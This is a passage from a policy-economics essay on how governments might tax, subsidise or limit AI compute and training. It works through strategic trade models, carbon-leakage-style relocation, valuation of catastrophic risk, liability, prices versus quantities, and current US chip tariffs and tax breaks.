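| None | $4.00 | $4.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 8.00 |
| Tax of $1.68 | $5.00 | $4.40 | 16.60 | 19.36 | 7.72 |

The tax makes the home firm raise its price, and the rival responds by raising its own. The home firm therefore loses fewer customers than if the rival's price stayed the same, and both countries gain at the buyers' expense. A subsidy has the opposite effect, with each firm cutting its price in response to the other. If both governments choose their best tax, about $1.75, each country gains about $20.2 million.

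Under price competition, a government that cares only about profit and one that cares only about reducing harm would both choose a tax. Under quantity competition, the government that cares only about profit would subsidise a lone home firm, however much harm its models did. If competition between developers becomes more like price competition once the shortage of computing power ends, a government that subsidises its developer will lose money even before counting harm.

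More generally, Eaton and Grossman find that the best policy depends on the gap between how foreign firms actually respond to the home firm and how the home firm expects them to respond. If the home firm predicts their responses correctly, free trade is best. Few governments could measure that gap for AI developers.

### Subsidising research instead of sales

Trade rules restrict export subsidies, so governments often support their firms' research instead. Spencer and Brander (1983) showed in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* that subsidies for cost-cutting research can also shift profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one.

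In the first export example, suppose each firm can also cut its running cost by *k* dollars per task if it spends 4*k*²/3 million dollars on research. Without a subsidy, each firm cuts its running cost by $2.40 per task, sells 4.8 million tasks and earns $15.36 million. A cut of $1.80 would minimize each firm's total cost of supplying that many tasks. Each firm does the extra research because a lower running cost commits it to selling more, which makes its rival sell less.

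If the home government pays its firm enough to cut the cost by $3, the home country's gain rises by $0.2 million, to $15.56 million, and the rival's falls to $13.50 million. If both governments choose their best research subsidy, each country gains only about $14.0 million. Compared with no subsidies, each then loses more than six times what a country gains by subsidizing alone.

Spencer and Brander's result changes if governments can subsidise exports too. An export subsidy shifts profit more directly than a research subsidy, and the best policy combines it with a tax on research, which removes the excess research that firms do to intimidate each other. Training is to some extent the AI industry's form of research, so a government free to subsidise AI exports might choose to tax training compute for purely commercial reasons. The World Trade Organization's ban on export subsidies applies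 to trade in goods and may not cover a model that foreign customers use over the internet.

When export subsidies aren't available, research subsidies are the more dependable choice for a single country. Staiger and Bagwell (1990), in *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries*, considered research with uncertain results. They found that if research lowers a firm's expected costs, a country has a strategic reason to subsidise it whether the firms compete on price or quantity, so its government can make the right choice without knowing which. This reason disappears if research makes costs more variable without changing their average.

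Governments have a stronger strategic reason to subsidise research when firms are in a race. Staiger's *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policies in Battles for Monopoly* studies markets in which the firm that wins the research contest takes all the customers. In these markets, a country has a strategic reason to subsidise research whether the research lowers costs on average or only makes them more variable. The commercial pressure on governments to subsidise is therefore hardest to escape in the kind of competition where haste is most dangerous.

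In both studies, a country with several firms also has a reason to tax research that lowers expected costs, because its firms spend money on it to take profit from each other. Subsidizing every American developer might help them compete against a Chinese one, but it would also increase this wasteful spending.

These economic models concern research that makes products cheaper or better. Safety research shifts profit only to the extent that customers will pay for safer AI. Rivalry between countries therefore gives governments a strong reason to fund capability research and a much weaker one to fund research into catastrophic risks.

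### When would a ban on subsidies help?

If countries end up worse off by subsidizing research, they could agree to ban the subsidies. Leahy and Neary (2009) found in *Multilateral Subsidy Games* that such a ban can help or harm, depending on how much each firm's research benefits its rivals.

They measure this spillover by *β*, the amount by which a firm's research cuts each rival's cost when it cuts the firm's own cost by $1. They also use *e* to measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When the firms compete on quantity and sell everything abroad, a ban makes the producing countries better off if

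*β* < *e*/2.

If the products are identical and less than 50 cents per dollar of research benefits spills over to the rival, research mainly takes sales from that rival, and governments subsidise it too much. If more than 50 cents spills over, governments subsidise research too little because each ignores the benefit to foreign firms, and banning subsidies would make matters worse.

Under price competition, a ban still helps only when the spillover is below a threshold, but the threshold changes. With two firms and *e* at 0.8, it is about 59 cents, compared with 40 cents under quantity competition.

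The case for a ban weakens further when the subsidising countries use the product themselves, because research lowers the prices their own customers pay. If the products are identical and governments count consumers' gains in full, Leahy and Neary's formulas imply that a ban is certain to help only if the spillover is below about 8 cents, and that with two countries it is never certain to help.

The size of the spillover from capability research is uncertain, but published safety research has a large spillover by design. An agreement to limit AI subsidies should therefore exempt safety research that developers publish. Leahy and Neary leave out external harm. Including it strengthens the case for banning subsidies for capability research, even if that research has a large spillover, because models do more harm if lower prices lead people to use them more.

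### What economists have found about AI

In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2018) made an early attempt to apply this theory to AI, examining how economies of scale, competition, and the creation and spread of knowledge would affect which countries succeed in the industry. Trade theories since the 1980s have identified some government interventions that could work, but they warn that these theories' recommendations are very sensitive to the form that economies of scale take and how knowledge spreads. For instance, a country gains little from subsidising research if the results quickly reach everybody, but the subsidy could repay its cost if the research creates a lasting local advantage.

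More recent work adds network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A popular AI model may have these effects because developers make software that works with it. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, model a home firm and a foreign firm that both sell to home customers. Each government can subsidise its own firm's research, and the home government can also tax the foreign firm's sales.

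In their model, the outcome of this contest depends on the strength of the network effects:

- When they are weak, the two countries together lose.
- At intermediate strength, the home country gains more than the foreign country loses.
- When they are strong and the products are poor substitutes or complement each other, both countries gain.

Both countries can gain from subsidies because customers ignore the value their use creates for others, which leaves the market too small without a subsidy. The effect is stronger for research that improves products than for research that cuts costs. In an earlier version, *Industrial Policy with Network Externalities*, Hashimzade and Sun found no case in which both countries gained from subsidies for cost-cutting research. In the October version, they found some, but fewer than for research that improves products.

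The earlier version lists AI platforms among the industries with network effects, but the leading AI models are close substitutes, which makes it less likely that both countries would gain. The economic model also omits the external harm from extra use. A policy that made both countries better off by expanding use could therefore leave them worse off once they counted accidents and misuse.

Hashimzade and Sun also find that when one country raises its research subsidy, the other has reason to raise its own. In the simple export example, by contrast, the home government's best subsidy falls from $3 to $2.25 if its rival pays $3. Hashimzade and Sun's result fits the escalation in American, European and Chinese support for semiconductors, though those governments may also have acted for national security reasons.

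Such escalation could also raise the risk of catastrophe. If two governments each made compute cheaper for their own developer, the effect would be the same as that of one subsidy open to both. Such a subsidy makes a disaster more likely if safety is hard to maintain as performance rises.

### How a compute tax can move training abroad

A government that taxes training compute while others don't may lose training runs to them. Suppose a developer plans a training run that would cost $1 billion at home, or $1.1 billion abroad because of the expense of moving data and staff. It would stay and pay an 8 per cent tax, which comes to $80 million, but a 12 per cent tax would come to $120 million, so it would save $20 million by leaving. The government would then collect nothing, and the developer would spend $100 million more to train the same model than it would have at home without the tax. Since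 the finished model is a file, the developer could send it back and continue to serve its home customers.

In this example, a higher tax has no further effect once it exceeds 10 per cent. Real developers would move at different tax rates. They could not move quickly, because data centres take time to build and developers sign large computing contracts in advance. A tax would therefore look more effective in its first year than it proved to be later, once developers had chosen sites for their next data centres. Shortages of electricity or chips in other countries would also slow the move.

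Training can shift abroad even if no developer moves. A tax raises home developers' costs, so foreign rivals win customers and can afford to train more. In the export example, a tax on home sales leads the rival firm to add half a task for each task the home firm cuts.

Let *h* be the harm the home country suffers from a unit of training at home. For each unit that the tax removes there, suppose that *ℓ* units appear abroad, and that each does *v* times as much harm to the home country. If the government considers only this harm, the best tax per unit is

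*t* = *h*(1 − *ℓv*).

If a unit of training does $200 of harm and half of the training lost at home reappears abroad, the tax should be $100 per unit when foreign training is equally dangerous. When foreign training is twice as dangerous, the tax should be zero, because the added harm from abroad cancels every reduction in harm at home. The right tax depends as much on the share of training that moves abroad (*ℓ*) and its relative danger (*v*) as on the harm itself, and there appear to be no good estimates of *ℓ* or *v* for frontier AI.

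A developer that leaves may also escape its home country's rules on testing and security, which would raise *v*. Another country could offer a low tax and weak rules to attract developers, because it would receive all the investment but bear only part of the harm.

### Charging at the border

A government can reduce the incentive to move abroad by charging companies for every model they sell in its market, wherever they trained it. A 12 per cent charge on the $1 billion training run in the example would then be $120 million whether the run took place at home or abroad, so moving would only add expense. Foreign developers would pay on the same basis for models they sold in that market.

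A charge on the whole training run could drive away a foreign developer that earned less than $120 million in the country. The government could instead charge in proportion to sales, so that a developer that made 40 per cent of its revenue there would owe $48 million. But the charge would then add only 4.8 per cent to the cost of the run, which would weaken its effect on training. If every country applied the same rule, their shares would add up to the full 12 per cent.

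Border charges also miss developers that sell only in other countries, although their models could still harm people in the home country. The charges would be difficult to collect on models that anyone can download free. The government would also need reliable information about training in countries that might refuse to provide it, and a developer could understate the size of its training run.

The charge could also hurt home users. In Hashimzade and Sun's model, the best tax on the foreign firm's sales tends to fall as network effects strengthen, and can become a subsidy when the products are poor substitutes. External harm would raise the best tax again. Trade barriers can also affect later research. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) models how tariffs alter the knowledge that trade carries between countries and the size of the market that rewards innovation.

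Governments would also be tempted to use border charges for profit. In Brander and Spencer's model, a country that buys from foreign firms with market power can gain by taxing imports, even if the product is harmless. With the numbers in the export example, the importing country's best duty is $3 per task if neither exporter receives a subsidy. If both exporting governments respond with their own best subsidies, each pays $1.71 per task and the duty rises to $3.43. Sales are then 6.86 million tasks, compared with 8 million with no government action, because the duty reduces use by more than the subsidies increase it. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that a charge presented as a safety measure was really a tariff.

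### What coordination would change

A border charge protects developers only in their home market, so a country that taxes its own developers still loses sales abroad. A common tax avoids this loss. Suppose each task in the export example does $3 of harm in each of the two producing countries and none in the country that buys it. The table gives each producing country's gain after subtracting this harm, in millions of dollars.

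| Policy per task | Home country | Rival country | Tasks sold (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government chooses what is best for itself: a subsidy of $0.60 | −10.08 | −10.08 | 8.4 |
| No tax or subsidy | −8.00 | −8.00 | 8.0 |
| Only the home government charges $3 | −11.00 | 4.00 | 7.0 |
| Both governments charge $3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.0 |

When the two governments act separately, both subsidise AI even though it does serious harm, because each wants the profit and ignores the damage in the other country. If only one charges a $3 tax, it mostly helps the other. If both charge $3, each country is about $10 million better off than under the subsidies. This is also the best common tax for the world, but higher prices reduce the benefit to buyers by $17.28 million. Buyers would probably oppose the agreement unless they received some of the tax revenue or expected to suffer some of the harm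 themselves.

Each government would still gain by cheating. If the home government secretly replaced its tax with a $1.50 subsidy, its country would gain $4.5 million and the rival country would lose $15.75 million. The two governments would therefore need to check each other's taxes and subsidies, including cheap electricity, public computing and military contracts that could return the tax to developers. Fast detection would make cheating less attractive, because the other government could drop its own tax before the cheater had gained much.

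## How large should the charge or payment be, and when is a limit better?

To set a tax or subsidy for AI safety, a government has to decide how much a lower risk of catastrophe is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut their economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones asks whether similar spending to reduce that risk would be worthwhile.

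American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year. For 340 million Americans the total is $34 trillion. By the same arithmetic, a $1 billion research programme pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 3 in 10 million.

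### What would the money achieve?

The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. In Jones's model, spending removes only part of it. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of *T* years, and if people spend a share *s* of GDP on safety every year until then,

risk = *R* × [1 − *m* + *m*(1 − *e*)^(*sT*)],

where *R* is the risk without any spending, *m* is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and *e* is the fraction of that removable part that a whole year's GDP would remove.

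In the central case, *R* is 1 per cent, *m* and *e* are both one-half, and *T* is 10 years. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how this changes with the assumptions.

| Change from the central case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
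| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend falls if spending is less effective, because it buys less, but also if it is much more effective, because less money is needed. If the risk is very small or very hard to reduce, the best amount is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

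These percentages look much too high, even using the model's own numbers. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the best amount to spend in the central case is zero.

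A modest change in assumptions is enough to justify spending again. The best amount is about 1.4 per cent of GDP a year if spending a full year's GDP would remove 90 per cent of the removable risk. The best amount is about 8 per cent of GDP if the risk without spending is 5 per cent, and AI researchers in a survey Jones cites gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent. The $100,000 calculation still holds, but the right budget depends on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

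### When the harm is larger than the firm

A harm tax avoids the need to choose a budget, because the developer decides how much safety is worth buying. But it works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the expected harm prevented is five times the cost. Tan's liability for the leader of a race fails in the same way when the harm exceeds the leader's assets.

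The government could instead charge the $10 billion in advance and reduce the charge if the developer installs the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from companies' policies.

Charging in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can test its product on a limited number of users before releasing it to everyone. If a charge can't exceed the developer's revenue, an advance charge still leads to the right decision about the full release, because any product whose expected harm exceeds its revenue should stay off the market anyway. But the developer tests on too many people, because it pays for only part of the harm the test might do.

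### When developers and governments disagree about the danger

A harm tax can fail even if the developer could pay for all the harm it causes. The harm becomes visible only after release, so the developer acts on what it expects to pay, and that expectation may be too optimistic.

Suppose releasing a model is worth $1 billion, all of which goes to the developer. The government puts the chance of $20 billion of harm at 10 per cent, so it expects a net loss of $1 billion. The developer puts the chance at 2 per cent. It expects a tax equal to the full harm to cost it $400 million, so it releases the model. A tax of five times the harm would stop the release, but a developer that agreed with the government's estimate would expect to pay $10 billion, and would hold back even a model worth $5 billion.

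The government would therefore need a different rate for each developer, based on what that developer really believed. It can't learn this by asking them. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, optimists should pay more, so every developer would claim to be worried.

Their solution is to limit how many people can use a risky model at first, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. The government doesn't need to know what developers believe, because all of them would want to test on more people than the limit allows. A tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number, but it would then effectively be a limit.

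This result assumes that the government's estimate of the danger is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay damages after harm occurs works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the danger, and courts can enforce payment. In a 2023 version of their paper, they found that neither approval nor testing was enough alone, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Economists disagree about whether limits should replace a harm tax, though a cap on what firms can pay strengthens the case for acting before release.

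### Taxing or restricting particular uses

The danger also depends on what customers do with a model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each industry chooses when to adopt a new technology. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries will then be unable to stop using it. The best yearly tax on an industry, as a share of what it produces with the technology, is

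tax = *μλη* × (*D* − *F*)/(*ρ* − *g*).

Here *μ* is the chance that the technology will prove harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the harm would then emerge, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't go back. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of output, *F* is the part that firms in the industry bear, *ρ* is the discount rate and *g* is the technology's growth rate.

Acemoglu and Lensman use illustrative values of 20, 5 and 50 per cent for *μ*, *λ* and *η*. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, in an industry where the damage is four times output and firms bear half of it, the tax is 71 per cent of output if growth is 2.6 per cent. If growth is 3.8 per cent, the tax is 500 per cent, which amounts to a ban. Faster growth calls for a higher tax because the damage grows with the technology's power. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology into every industry at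 the lower growth rate, and almost 60 years at the higher one. These illustrative results show how sensitive the right tax is to numbers that nobody knows well.

A single rate for all industries generally does worse than separate rates. It delays adoption everywhere but can't change which industries adopt first, and the most harmful uses may be the ones that cost firms least. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could damage democracy while making money for social media companies. A government can instead ban the technology in the most harmful industries until the danger looks small enough. A single rate or a ban can improve on doing nothing, and combining them is better still.

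A training-compute tax is a single rate in this sense, because a developer pays the same whether hospitals or fraudsters use its model. Limits on dangerous uses would therefore be a useful addition. To set them, the government would need to know roughly which uses are worst, which the EU's AI Act already tries to identify, but it would not need to put an exact price on each.

### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a price and a limit

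Even when a government knows the likely harm, it may not know what it would cost firms to avoid it. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a government in this position should set a price and let firms choose the quantity, or set the quantity itself. With full information the two give the same result. Otherwise,

advantage of the price = *σ*² × (*B″* + *C″*)/(2*C″*²).

*B″* is how much the benefit of one more unit changes as the quantity rises, and is normally negative. *C″* is how much the cost of one more unit rises, and *σ*² is the variance of that cost, which measures the government's uncertainty about it. If the result is negative, a limit is better.

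Suppose a developer can run *q* units of safety tests. The last unit is worth 12 − 3*q* million dollars to society and costs the developer either *q* − 1 or *q* + 1 million, with equal probability. The developer learns its costs before it decides, but the government doesn't. On average, three units are best, so the government can either require three or pay $3 million per unit.

| Developer's costs | Best number of units | With a requirement | With a payment |
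|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Low | 3.25 | 3 | 4 |

The developer responds too strongly to the payment. The average loss compared with the best amount is $1.125 million with the payment and $0.125 million with the requirement. In the formula, the variance is 1, *B″* is −3 and *C″* is 1, so the payment's advantage over the requirement is 1 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, which matches the $1 million difference. If the benefit of another unit fell by only 0.5 with each unit added, the advantage would be +0.25 and the payment would be better.

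Weitzman's example of the first case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. If the government offers a price for flights, too many planes may come, or too few, which would be a disaster.

Some dangers from frontier AI resemble the rescue. Security that is slightly too weak to stop thieves from copying a model may be almost worthless, while security far beyond what is needed adds little. The benefit of another unit of security therefore falls steeply around the required level, which favours a limit. For everyday harms such as spam or bad advice, each extra task does about as much harm as the last, so *B″* is close to zero and a charge is better.

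The formula also assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits. In AI the two may rise together, because a breakthrough could make a model both more expensive to hold back and more dangerous to release. In the testing example, if the value of each unit rose or fell by $1 million along with its cost, the three-unit requirement would be best in both cases. This possibility strengthens the case for limits on the most dangerous models. But a limit set at the wrong level can do as much harm as a wrong price, and Weitzman stresses that governments need the same information to choose either one well.

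When several countries regulate separately, each may choose the wrong kind of policy because it counts only its own benefit. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that the rule still tells a country what is best for itself when harm crosses borders, provided that the countries' uncertainties are independent. Suppose *C″* is 1 and *B″* is −1.5 for the world, shared equally between two countries. Each country counts a *B″* of only −0.75 and chooses a price, although a limit would be better for the two together.

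### How market power changes the rule

Weitzman's rule assumes that firms respond to their costs as competitive firms would. *On the comparative advantage of tradable emission permits* (Heuson, 2013) reports that the rule is biased when polluting firms have market power.

The earlier example of firms selling AI tasks shows one way this can happen. The price there falls by $1 for each extra million tasks. Suppose the harm done by the next task rises by *h* dollars for each extra million, and the running cost is uncertain but the same for all firms. With many competing firms, a tax is better than fixing the number of tasks if *h* is below 1. With *n* firms competing on quantity, it is better if

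*h* < 1 + 2/*n*.

The threshold is 3 for a monopoly and about 1.67 for three firms. Firms with market power change their output less when their costs change, so a tax is less likely to produce a quantity that is far from the best level. A cap also can't make firms sell more when market power has already pushed sales below that level. In this example, the original rule therefore favors limits too readily. This conclusion applies to the total use of AI and doesn't weaken the case for requiring a minimum level of safety.

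### A safety standard that is too weak

A minimum standard can still reduce safety if it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can improve the model's safety, and they share the revenue.

Suppose each point of final safety brings in $20 million, which the two firms split equally, and raising safety by *n* points costs a firm *n*² million dollars. Without regulation, each firm adds five points, so the product's safety reaches 10. The developer receives $100 million and spends $25 million on safety, leaving a profit of $75 million.

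Now the government requires the specialist to reach at least 8, which the product already exceeds. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist must add all eight points. The specialist still makes $16 million, so it stays in business, and the developer earns $80 million without spending anything. Final safety falls from 10 to 8. Any standard between 7.5 and 10 has this effect.

A standard of 12 would raise safety, because the specialist would leave the market unless the developer did some of the work. The government could also require the developer to reach 5 before passing the model on, which would bring the product back to 10. The paper finds that well-chosen standards for both firms can make the product safer and leave both better off. Tsoy's more detailed model does not reproduce the backfiring effect, so the effect may be less general than the example suggests. Governments can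 easily avoid it anyway by applying the standard to frontier developers as well as to the businesses that use their models.

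## What do governments tax and subsidise now, and could they administer more?

No government appears to tax AI training directly, but several change the price of computing power through tax breaks, tariffs and export rules. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, these measures make computing power cheaper at home and harder to buy in China. The effect at home could soon reverse, because it depends on a tariff exemption that the government is reviewing.

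### Tax breaks for computing

A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years. Under a law that Congress passed in July 2025, it can deduct the whole cost in the first year. The same law restored an immediate deduction for the cost of research done in the United States. From 2022, companies had to spread that deduction over five years. The research deduction applies equally to safety and capability research.

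Faster deductions are worth less than they sound, because the company gains only by getting the same tax saving sooner. At the federal tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting $100 million of servers saves $21 million whether the company deducts it immediately or over several years. If the alternative is to deduct $20 million a year for five years, starting now, and the company discounts the future at 8 per cent a year, the immediate deduction is worth about $2.9 million more.

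State tax breaks can be worth more. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and at a rate of 6 per cent the exemption saves $6 million on the same servers. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the legislature's audit commission. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data-centre incentives or attach conditions to them.

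The 2025 law also raised the tax credit for building chip plants from 25 to 35 per cent of the investment, provided that construction starts by the end of 2026. The credit will affect the price of compute only once the plants open. Some governments also supply computing. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers that opened in Bristol in July 2025, and the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025. The European fund is a small fraction of the roughly $800 billion in computing contracts that Anthropic alone has signed.

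### A tariff that spares American data centres

In January 2026, the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (White House, 2026) says the tariff does not apply to chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions, including research, startups and data centres.

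The tariff exceptions cover most of what developers buy. Importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the tariff (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A 25 per cent duty on all of those imports would have come to $35.8 billion, although importers would have bought less if they had to pay it. The data-centre exception covers only sites above 100 megawatts, so it helps the largest operators most, whereas a tax meant to restrain frontier training would fall most heavily on them.

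The exception may not last. The Commerce Department's review of it was due on 1 July but was still under way in late October. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government planned a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The government proposed separate tariffs under a different law in November, and these spare chips and servers from most countries. The deadline for a final decision on those is 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

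*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, estimates the effect of ending the exception. It calculates that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres and cost the country about $180 billion a year in investment and output. That figure overstates the welfare loss, because investors would invest some of the money elsewhere and the government would collect revenue. It also leaves out any harm that the extra computing might cause.

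The faster deduction and the sales-tax exemption together save about $9 million on the $100 million of servers. If all the servers were imported, the full tariff would add $25 million, so American policy would on balance make them about 16 per cent more expensive. Like a flat compute tax, the tariff would raise the cost of safety work and serving customers as well as training.

Other costs for data centres are already rising. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that the Senate passed a bill in November to make data centres pay for their energy and for transmission network upgrades, and that the bill now goes to the House. Voters backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald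 Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

### A share of chip sales to China

The January tariff applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. It replaced an unusual 2025 deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling weaker chips in China. For the more powerful H200, President Trump first asked for 50 per cent, Nvidia's Jensen Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25, according to Huang's testimony as reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

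The government collects this share as a tariff, apparently for legal reasons. Representative Gregory Meeks, a critic of the deal, said Nvidia's top lawyer had told Congress there was no lawful way to simply hand over company profits (*Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, The New Republic). The chips have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can charge import duty on them before they leave again.

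The revenue has been modest. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, so a 25 per cent share would be at most $600 million. By mid-November the company had stopped these shipments, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China was also restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter.

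The charge makes compute in China more expensive than it would be under free trade, but not necessarily more expensive than before, because it came with a policy allowing sales that the government would previously have refused by default. By May 2026, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The government set the rate through bargaining rather than by estimating harm, and earning money from each sale gives it a reason to approve more.

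### Public money for safety

Direct public funding for AI safety is much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In the United States, the 2026 budget gives up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does similar testing. That money is part of at least $55 million for AI research at the center's parent agency, which has asked for $73 million for 2027, partly to expand the center. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost more than 90 times the center's maximum budget for 2026.

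Developers can also deduct their own safety research from taxable profit, but that doesn't make it cheaper relative to capability research. On balance, American policy subsidises compute slightly and safety research hardly at all. The ranking from trade theory suggests the opposite for a government worried mainly about external harm.

A government that wanted to tax compute could start by withdrawing the existing tax breaks. In the server example, this would raise the cost by about as much as a 9 or 10 per cent tax, without requiring a new collection system. But it would affect all computing, including the servers that run models for customers.

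### Who could report training compute?

A tax needs a base, the quantity the government measures and taxes. Governments could use several bases for AI, but the easiest to measure are the least closely connected to frontier training.

| Tax base | Who has the records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Customs | Customs can't tell how a buyer will use a chip |
| Electricity at data centres | Utilities | Much of it powers computing unrelated to AI |
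| Computing bought from data centres | Data-centre operators | Developers can build their own |
| Computing used for training | Operators and developers | Developers can mislabel jobs |
| Tokens sold | Developers | It leaves out training |

Governments could tax the electricity that data centres use, since utilities already meter it and can treat data centres as a separate class of customer. Ohio's regulator makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. But a developer could lower its electricity tax by installing more efficient chips, or use those chips to train a larger model with the same power.

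A tax on bought computing would reach training more directly, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that large firms could avoid it by building or running their own data centres. The government would also have to tax internal use, which has no sale price, by charging a fixed amount per unit of computing.

Export controls show that governments are willing to count computing in this way. A November 2026 Commerce Department rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and the government adds up capacity across linked sites. The rule exempts one kind of use, systems that recommend products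 or posts.

This is a useful precedent, but it covers only the capacity a customer can use, and a training tax would have to cover what the customer does with it. Enforcement is also unproven. According to Meeks, Nvidia's lawyer knew of no checks the company had made on H200 chips after they reached China.

### Can training be told apart from use?

According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cloud companies can tell the two apart using records they already keep. Developers keep records too. Anthropic's audited accounts separate the cost of serving customers from its other computing costs.

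The line between training and ordinary use is less clear inside a modern training run. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from those that score well. Producing the answers is the same kind of computing as serving customers, so a developer could do that part in a separate job, describe it as ordinary use and pay tax only on the learning step. It could also use one model's answers to train another.

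Tax authorities could deal with some of this by taxing all computing that doesn't serve a paying customer. They would then need to check sales against computing records, which is easier than inspecting how a model learns. The tax would also cover safety research unless the government exempted it, and an exemption would again require officials to distinguish safety work from other work.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests a cruder test for who should pay, under which all of a company's data-centre use could be taxable if it advertises an AI product. That would be easy to apply to frontier developers, because they openly sell AI, but it would also tax a lot of harmless computing at a company such as Google.

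### What happens as training becomes more efficient?

A fixed tax on computing weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A 10 per cent tax on training costs would have collected over $10 million on OpenAI's GPT-4, but only about $500,000 on the final run of DeepSeek's V3, a better model.

The tax rate on training compute has to rise with training efficiency to keep the same effect on safety. In the earlier example, the best tax was $150 on a unit of compute that added $200 of expected harm. If better methods let half a unit do the same work and cause the same harm, each unit adds $400 of expected harm and the tax should be $300. If efficiency doubled every year, a rate left unchanged for three years would be an eighth of what it should be.

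Total tax revenue might still grow during that time because developers keep buying more computing, so it would be a poor sign of whether the tax was working. The government would need regular estimates of how dangerous a model developers could build with a given amount of computing, and developers would know more about this than the government.

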